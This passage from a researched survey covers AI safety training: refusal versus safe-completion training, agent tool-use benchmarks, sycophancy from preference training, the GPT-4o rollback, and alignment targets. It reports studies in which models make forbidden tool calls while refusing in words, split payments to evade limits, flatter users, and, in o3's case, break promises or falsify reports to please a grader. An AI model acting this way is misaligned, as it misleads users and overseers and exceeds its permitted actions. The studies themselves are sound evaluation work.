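Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on two pairs of models. For a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-5's results can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone.

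The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

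The one exception in the controlled comparison was malicious requests about illicit behaviour, on which the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. The extra failures may have occurred because a model that tries to offer partial help has more chances to reveal too much.

OpenAI trained the safe-completion models to follow a policy it had written, and the automated grader applied the same policy. High safety grades therefore show that the models learned to follow the policy, but someone who disagrees with it might not find their answers safe. For helpfulness, the grader gave a bare refusal 1 out of 4, a refusal with safety information 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. The safe-completion model in the controlled comparison gained more than a point in helpfulness on malicious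 prompts, but much of that gain could have come just from adding advice to its refusals.

A separate human evaluation partly addresses this objection. Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completion |
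|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Helpfulness improved much more than safety, as one would expect if the main effect was to replace bare refusals with something useful. The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

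When the safe-completion models failed, their answers tended to be less dangerous. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 prompts about biological risks. Among the answers that broke the policy, a grader that had not seen the policy rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was more helpful by about half a point out of 4.

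### Later models on dual-use requests

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models adjust their help to the user's intent. They built 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Each set contains a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the request, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Because the task stays the same within a set, a change in the model's response is more likely to reflect the change in intent.

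The researchers scored 20 models by multiplying helpfulness by safety, much as OpenAI's reward does, except that safety could only be 0 or 1. GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, came first with an average of 0.56, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50. The average across all models was 0.42. On the dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average model 0.48. Models can't realistically get a perfect score across all three versions, since there is often little they can safely do for a malicious user, but they had plenty of room to improve on the dual-use prompts.

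Rewording a question still changed the outcome for many models. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the dual-use requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For another 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely, as o3 had with the fireworks.

More surprisingly, the grader judged 58% of general answers about the risky subject unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers to the original request. When the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the grader judged only 19% of answers unsafe. A general answer can still explain which weak point to exploit or why a method works. In the worked example, the outline earned 0.6 only because the grader considered it fully safe, and it would earn nothing with s = 0.

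These percentages do not show that general answers cause more harm than detailed ones. Models may give general answers mostly when a request is already risky, and OpenAI's policy permits overviews that a stricter grader could call unsafe. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, while a typical human rater differed from the others by 0.56. The broad pattern is more reliable than small differences between models.

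Uppaal and colleagues also looked at why models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the prompts it had failed on, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a restricted one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose the unrestricted answer, so they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail when answering the same prompts. This fits its training, which teaches it to reason about limits, but it shows that a model can identify the right limit and still exceed it.

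Partial answers also make refusal rates a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology prompts. Nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. That partial help ranged from a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject, and both would count the same in a refusal rate.

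### From refusing in words to refusing in actions

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. To use a tool, the model writes a structured message called a tool call. For a bank transfer, the call might name the transfer function, the amount and the recipient. Other software then carries out the instruction, often before anyone has read the model's reply.

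Refusal training has mostly used conversations in which the model could only write text. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training carries over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to a model three times, once as ordinary chat, once with tools and ordinary instructions, and once with tools and a more pressing style of request. Half of the requests were harmful and half harmless. A program checked each tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or making a trade without the required approval.

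Their main measure leaves out the requests that a model would have accepted anyway:

divergence = unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat / requests refused in chat

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The table gives the results for all five open models under ordinary instructions. The last three columns show the divergence separately for system prompts that were neutral, contained safety reminders or encouraged tool use.

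| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Neutral | Safety reminders | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. A developer could not have told from the chat results alone which model was the safer agent. The more pressing requests raised divergence in only two of the five models, Qwen and Mistral, so pressure from the user explains little of the gap.

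A low divergence can also be misleading. Command-R, which has the lowest, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its apparent caution probably comes more from a tendency not to use tools, or an inability to use them, than from good judgement about when to use them.

### Why access to tools makes a difference

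In Gupta and colleagues' test, the prompts that came with tools also named the tools, while the chat prompts did not, so the difference in wording could account for some of the gap. To separate these influences, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models, keeping the harmful request the same and changing its context one step at a time.

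Telling a model in the system prompt that it was an agent, without giving it any tools, made little difference to refusals. Showing it the tools while asking for a reply in ordinary language reduced refusals in all eight models, and instructing it to act reduced them further. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat, 40% or 55% when shown the tools, depending on the exact instructions, and 10% when told to use them. The refusal rate of Google's Gemma-4-12B fell least, from 94% to 78%. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers used a language model to judge the chat replies but looked for harmful tool calls in the conditions with tools, though this is unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

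Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, with or without tools. With tools, however, the internal signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before a model refused. Gupta and colleagues found that activity along the refusal direction was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of them, mainly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

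Tools can also lead models to break rules during ordinary work. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two open models that a single bank transfer could not exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger payment was forbidden. When Llama 3.1 70B could only reply in text, it never suggested breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of the simplest scenarios, and in 85% of those that described the payment as something else, such as an internal adjustment. In one case, it refused a request to move $2,000 in chat but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

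The smaller Mistral 7B obeyed the limit in all the simplest scenarios but broke it in 76% of the ambiguous ones. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but its results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of scenarios of some types. The contrast is clearest for Llama. The study covers only two models and one kind of task, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that the problem can occur even when the user has no bad intentions.

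### Refusing and acting in the same run

The GAP benchmark tests something slightly different. Gupta and colleagues compared a refusal in one conversation with a tool call in another, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for both in the same run. A model counts towards the GAP rate if it makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its final message without revealing any personal data. In February 2026, they tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks in six regulated fields. These are the shares of runs in which a model made no forbidden tool call:

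| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Most of the scenarios included an attempt to persuade the model to break its rules, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models misbehave in everyday use.

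GPT-5.2 had the highest GAP rate, at 21% of runs with the neutral prompt and 28% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. With the encouraging prompt, it refused in words 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it also made a forbidden call. The corresponding figure for Claude was 7%. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after adopting safe-completion training, so better text answers to dual-use requests evidently did not guarantee safe actions.

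Claude did much better overall, but mostly because it used tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of them. Avoiding tools is a sensible response to a harmful request, so Claude deserves some credit, but its overall result gives little evidence of how well it distinguishes permitted from forbidden calls once it begins to act. Claude's written reasoning also shows that it recognised the risk in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs without enforcement and went ahead anyway. In one run with enforcement, it identified an attempt to manipulate it, reasoned that the access controls would stop anything improper, and requested four secret credentials.

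The order of events affects how serious the GAP cases are. Because the benchmark scores refusal from the message after the last tool call, some models may have opened a confidential record, read it and then properly declined to share it. For a tool that only reads data, this is much better than handing the data over, though the access itself may be a violation. Refusing after a payment or deletion would be too late. The tools were simulated, and the benchmark counted any attempt at a forbidden call, even one that a real system would have blocked.

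GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the leading models when the researchers tested them, so the gap was not limited to small open models in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these results can't show whether the gap has closed.

### What reminders, barriers and training change

Safety reminders are the easiest remedy to try, and they help. In the GAP benchmark, the reminder told the model to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain any refusal instead of proceeding. This reduced forbidden calls in all six models. GPT-5.2 improved most, with its share of runs without a forbidden call rising from 31% to 73%. But in 219 runs with the reminder, about 5% of the total, the models still made a forbidden call and then refused in words. Reminders also reduced divergence in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested,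 by 22 points in Gemma but only 2 in Mistral.

When a model's safety depends this heavily on a few sentences in the system prompt, it depends on the developer who writes them. Encouraging tool use led to more forbidden calls in five of the six GAP models, and a developer could add such encouragement simply to make an agent more thorough. DeepSeek was the exception because it made fewer tool calls of every kind.

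A developer can also place software between the model and its tools to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the results. When Cartagena and Teixeira did this with the neutral prompt, leaks of personal data fell by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. There was no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, so the protection came entirely from the software. It would not cover an action that the developer had not anticipated when writing its rules.

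There is some evidence that training on written refusals can carry over to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool that fetched a web page, along with harmful requests that pointed to a relevant page. When a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, none of which involved tools.

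In three of the seven models, this training reduced harmful page requests by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Of the other four, one became less willing to fetch pages for harmless requests, two stopped fetching them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result comes from a single training run, and fetching a page is a less serious action than moving money. Refusal can therefore transfer from text to tool use, but it did not do so reliably with this training.

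Preventing a tool call doesn't always prevent a harmful answer. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it gave a harmful answer from memory to another 60%. Nawal and colleagues therefore recommend checking the answer whether or not the model used its tool.

The same reasoning applies to the reward used in training. In safe-completion training, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the graders evaluate the user's prompt and the model's final response. If a developer used them unchanged to train an agent, a model that sent a forbidden payment and then wrote a polite refusal could still receive a high score, because the payment would not be part of the graders' input. The safety score would have to cover every action the model took. A middle option between full compliance and refusal is also harder to provide for actions. A model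 can limit its answer about a dangerous procedure to general terms, but a payment has no equivalent, so the model's alternatives are to ask for authorisation, prepare the payment for a person to approve, or decline.

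## User intent, labeler approval and the user's interests

Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to follow user intent, but they trained it to earn labelers' approval. The two can differ, and neither guarantees that an answer is good for the person who asked. Both differ most from the user's interests when people hope to hear something that isn't true.

### From a person's interests to a reward

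Suppose a man is about to put his savings into a café. His business plan counts one month's rent as the rent for the whole year, so the café would lose money from the start. He pastes the plan into a chatbot, says he has worked on it for months, and asks what is great about it.

It is in the user's interest to learn about the mistake in the rent before he signs a lease. But he intends only to get encouragement, and he can't ask about a mistake he doesn't know about. His prompt also doesn't say whether he will sign the lease tomorrow, or that he would want to hear about any serious mistake.

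If this prompt became training data, a labeler would have to work out what he wanted from the text alone. OpenAI asked its labelers to infer the user's intent and to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. Labelers marked about 8% of the comparison prompts as ambiguous. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, OpenAI suggested that labelers ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. By that test, a labeler with no savings at stake might prefer the praise.

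The labeler then compares two answers, one that only praises the plan and one that also mentions the rent. A labeler who doesn't check the arithmetic may find the second answer needlessly negative. The comparison records which answer the labeler preferred but not why, and the reward model combines it with thousands of other people's choices. The score the policy then receives doesn't reflect the lease or the savings.

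Labelers can also make up for what a user leaves out of a request. A labeler who notices a mistake the user didn't mention will probably choose the answer that points it out, and the model may then learn to look for such problems. This depends on labelers having the time and knowledge to notice them.

### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues write that their training data most directly reflected the preferences of their labelers, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of the roughly 40 labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the labelers who didn't answer may have differed from those who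 did.

The researchers also influenced the labels. They instructed the labelers and selected them partly for agreement with their own judgements. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI used a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers on both tasks. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also meant that the labelers' choices were not an independent check on the researchers' judgement.

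OpenAI's customers influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts. Customers don't always want what their users want. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. The waitlisted customers also didn't represent everyone who uses language models or is affected by them. If the café owner had used an app built by one of these customers, he would have had no direct say in how the model was trained.

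Ouyang and colleagues write that they aimed at inferred user intention "for simplicity" and refer readers to a philosophical paper that distinguishes intention from several other possible targets.

### Six possible targets

That paper is by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could be aligned with. For the café owner's request, they can lead to different answers:

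| Target | The model does what… | Response to the café owner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | Lists the plan's strengths and nothing else |
| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | Encourages him, or gives a frank opinion if he was really after one |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour suggests he prefers | Praises the plan, if he usually leaves after criticism |
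| Informed (or ideal) preferences | the user would want if he were rational and informed | Tells him about the rent |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | Tells him about the rent and may advise him not to risk all his savings |
| Values | it morally ought to do, according to an individual or a society | Also considers other people, such as a brother who is lending him money |

Gabriel finds problems with each of these targets. A system that follows instructions literally can produce a result nobody wanted, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Following people's intentions avoids this problem, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to pursue that goal. But a system may need to know a great deal about people's culture and institutions to understand what they mean. People can also intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful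 to others.

Revealed preferences have the advantage that a system can observe them. But many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and people's everyday choices are little evidence of what they would want in rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, for instance because they are addicted or don't know the consequences. Some want to restrict or hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

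Aligning a system with a user's informed preferences corrects for ignorance and poor reasoning, but someone has to decide what the user would want under better conditions, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm. Aligning it with the user's interests addresses self-harm more directly. Gabriel notes that people broadly agree on the main parts of a good life, including health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. But stealing can be in a person's interest, so a system that served one user's interests could still wrong someone else.

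Gabriel favours the last target, partly because moral principles can include the others. For example, a principle could let people direct a system as they like unless this would harm someone else. That leaves the problem of who chooses the principles when people disagree.

Preference training doesn't fit neatly into any of Gabriel's six targets. A labeler's choice reveals the labeler's own preferences about an answer meant for somebody else. A user's thumbs-up comes closer to Gabriel's third target, revealed preferences, and has the weaknesses he describes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, because they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

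These distinctions make no practical difference to most requests. An accurate translation of a French sentence satisfies all six. Even an answer to the café owner could satisfy most of them by praising what is good about the plan and then pointing out the rent. But training may give a higher score to the answer that leaves out the rent.

### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or of their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), an influential early study of its causes, analysed the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. The study described each pair of answers using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Other things being equal, people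 preferred truthful answers, but they also preferred answers that matched the user's views, and this agreement was consistently one of the most predictive features.

This showed that the comparisons contained some reward for agreement, but not how much of it would reach the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes the problem worse. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sorted the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. For the ideal policy described earlier in connection with the KL penalty, the effect of training is

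change in P(agree) = p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here p is the probability that the starting model agrees, m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over its corrections, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sycophancy increases whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, so that labelers would prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 54%. Halving β to 0.5, which weakens the KL penalty, raises it to 76%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same one-point gap with β = 1 would raise the rate to less than 3%, so a model that is already sure of the facts is much less affected.

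The gap between the rewards comes from comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correction. Under light optimisation, what matters is the average log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer:

bias = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of labelers who prefer it. A simple majority of comparisons isn't enough to make this positive. Imagine one agreeing answer that labelers compare with ten different corrections. If 60% of labelers prefer it to nine of the corrections, but only 1% prefer it to the tenth, which is excellent, the average is about −0.09. The reward then slightly favours correction overall, even though agreement won nine of the ten contests.

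Shapira and colleagues also tested several public reward models. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. So the same training can make a model more honest on some questions and more flattering on others, depending on what the reward model learned. In their comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the supervised fine-tuned version.

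In Shapira and colleagues' test, the reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, so comparisons can teach a model to disagree. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) draws that conclusion because it considers sycophancy a structural feature of training on positive preferences. It argues that a comparison reduces everything the labeler cares about to one choice and leaves agreement as an easily learned sign of quality.

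*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion from three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. Many of the largest differences occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards flattery seems concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, so it is easy to miss in an average.

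One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with β = 1, it is one point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. They did not test this penalty, although they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one worked. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. The model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through what it emphasises.

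Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. This would apply more to ChatGPT's users, who rate answers to their own prompts, than to InstructGPT's labelers, who mostly judged answers to other people's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

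OpenAI learned how much user ratings can matter when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published two reports explaining what had gone wrong.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had expected each change to help, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that the company had focused too much on short-term reactions.

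OpenAI's checks before the release had not stopped the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

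The thumbs-up ratings came from users, so no labeler had to guess what a user wanted, yet the model became worse for users. The café owner might well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praised his plan, because he rates it months before he runs out of money. Ratings would reflect his interests better if he gave them after the café had been open for a year, but few developers can wait that long or trace the result back to a particular answer.

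OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings. The episode still shows that a developer can measure users' approval accurately and be misled by it.

### What sycophancy does to users

Controlled experiments have also found that what users like can conflict with what helps them. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments about personal conflicts with a total of 1,604 participants, in work first released in 2025. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that such preferences create an incentive to keep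 models sycophantic.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. This makes the problem hard for users to correct on their own, because they are less suspicious of the models that are more likely to mislead them.

The paper treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. A sycophantic model can mislead people without saying anything false, by selecting evidence that fits what they already believe. Suppose the café owner thinks his plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and the chatbot gives him five points in its favour. If he assumes that each point is twice as likely to come up for a sound plan as for a bad one, his odds rise from 1:1 to 32:1, or about 97%. But if the chatbot would have found five good points in any plan, his estimate should stay at 50%.

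Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which users stated a wrong answer as their opinion, and models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Tests from 2026 show that a model can do well in one setting and badly in another, as GPT-5.1 did when Chen and colleagues placed false claims inside work tasks.

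On moral and political questions, there may be no agreed fact for the model to get wrong. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, therefore looked at why a model changes its position. A model may properly do so when a user offers a new argument or evidence, but not just because the user insists or seems annoyed. In a small test of 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o, both models tended to shift towards the user's view and scored poorly on giving principled reasons for the change. The score depends on what the researchers count as a principled reason, which they acknowledge is open to dispute.

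### When a model serves its grader

A sycophantic model puts the user's approval ahead of the user's interests. A reward-seeking model may pursue the user's approval only if it predicts that doing so will be rewarded. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs about its grader to test whether it would follow the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy's behaviour matched the preference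 attributed to its grader, the model was following the grader over the users or leadership.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages of o3 sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between any two of the other three, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that o3 had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing the documents.

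They then tested whether o3 would break a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary test could have made it look better aligned. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

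The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The o3 run used graders for coding and similar work, so it doesn't show that a reward model trained on human preferences would have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model's awareness of its grader may depend on the setting, and that a chatbot trained on human feedback might show it more in conversation than in code.

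If RLHF produces a reward-seeking model, changing the reward so that it no longer favors flattery may solve less than it seems to. A developer could train such a model to tell the café owner about his rent, but the model would do so only while it predicted that graders would favor frankness.

### The case for aligning to intent

Some researchers think that alignment should aim at intent and leave the choice of values to people and institutions. Paul Christiano, who later worked on InstructGPT, took this position in a 2018 essay, where he called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such a system can still misunderstand a request or lack the knowledge to carry it out. Christiano wanted to separate these failures from the more worrying case of a capable system that is trying to do something else.

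Intent alignment gives researchers a narrower problem, because they can teach a model to follow an instruction in French without first settling what a good life is. It also leaves users in charge of their own decisions. Once the café owner knows about the rent, he may still decide to open the café, perhaps because he has always wanted one and can afford to lose the money. A model that tried to stop him for his own good would be taking over his decision. If people want an AI system to obey certain moral limits, it also helps to have one that reliably does what they intend.

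Gabriel and others accept part of this argument. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that alignment with instructions and intentions may be an important stepping stone, but that value alignment also requires people to collectively agree on principles. Someone who rejects alignment with intent as the final goal can therefore still see progress towards it as useful.

The argument is a good reply to the complaint that InstructGPT did not resolve moral disagreements, since Ouyang and colleagues never set out to resolve them. It is a weaker defence of preference training as a method of intent alignment. If the café owner wanted an honest opinion and received only praise, the model failed to follow his intent. A version of o3 that breaks a promise because it expects a reward is even further from Christiano's definition, as it isn't trying to do what its users or developers want.

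It is also unclear how much an unstated intention includes. The café owner presumably expects to hear about a mistake that would ruin him, even though he asked only for praise. But a model that also advises him on his savings, marriage and health is acting on a theory of his interests rather than on his intent. Developers have to choose how far a model should go, so aiming at intent still requires their own judgement.

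The definition also doesn't say whose intent should count. A model could do exactly what an app company intends and fail the app's users, or the other way round. People outside the conversation have interests too, including the café owner's brother and anyone a user means to harm. Christiano's approach leaves such conflicts to laws, institutions and the people who give the instructions. Until they settle a conflict, the model's default behavior depends on how the developer trained it.

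## What one reward does with people who disagree

Labelers who understand exactly what a user needs can still prefer different answers, but the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for such differences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula is a model of noise. Under this model, random error shifts the answers' scores each time someone compares them, and the person picks the answer with the higher resulting score. If 60% of labelers choose answer A, the formula treats the other 40% as people who share the majority's taste but made a mistake.

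InstructGPT's data can't show how often this is true, because most comparisons had only one labeler. The labelers' 73% agreement rate would arise if there were always a better answer and each labeler had an 84% chance of picking it. It would also arise if labelers were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split, with fixed preferences, on the rest. Pooling the comparisons averages out mistakes in the first case, but in the second, more than half of the comparisons have no shared preference to find. Ouyang and colleagues suggest having several labelers judge the same examples to find out where they disagree. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

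### Two groups and one score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company training a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. The company asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although poorer students need to know about it to see how they could afford college.

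Suppose that answer A leaves the grant out and answer B includes it. With invented numbers, 60% of users are 1 point better off with A than with B, and the other 40% are 5 points worse off. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model predicts this rate when A's lead is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training makes the odds of A equal to exp(0.405/β), where β is the price of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. But the average effect of giving users A instead of B is

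0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

Users would be better off on average if the model always gave B. A million more comparisons would only confirm that 60% of people prefer A.

The first of two problems here is that the comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. If the poorer students lost 1 point instead of 5, A would be better by 0.2 points on average, but every comparison would come out the same.

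The second fault is that the model almost never gives the minority's answer. This would happen even if the poorer students lost only 1 point, so it is separate from the first fault, and it comes from the optimisation. With β = 1, the model would give A 60% of the time, in line with the vote. With a small enough β, it would give A almost every time, even though the vote is the same. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the general rule that if every answer on one side of an issue scores at least Δ points above every answer on the other side, training multiplies the odds of the first side by at least exp(Δ/β).

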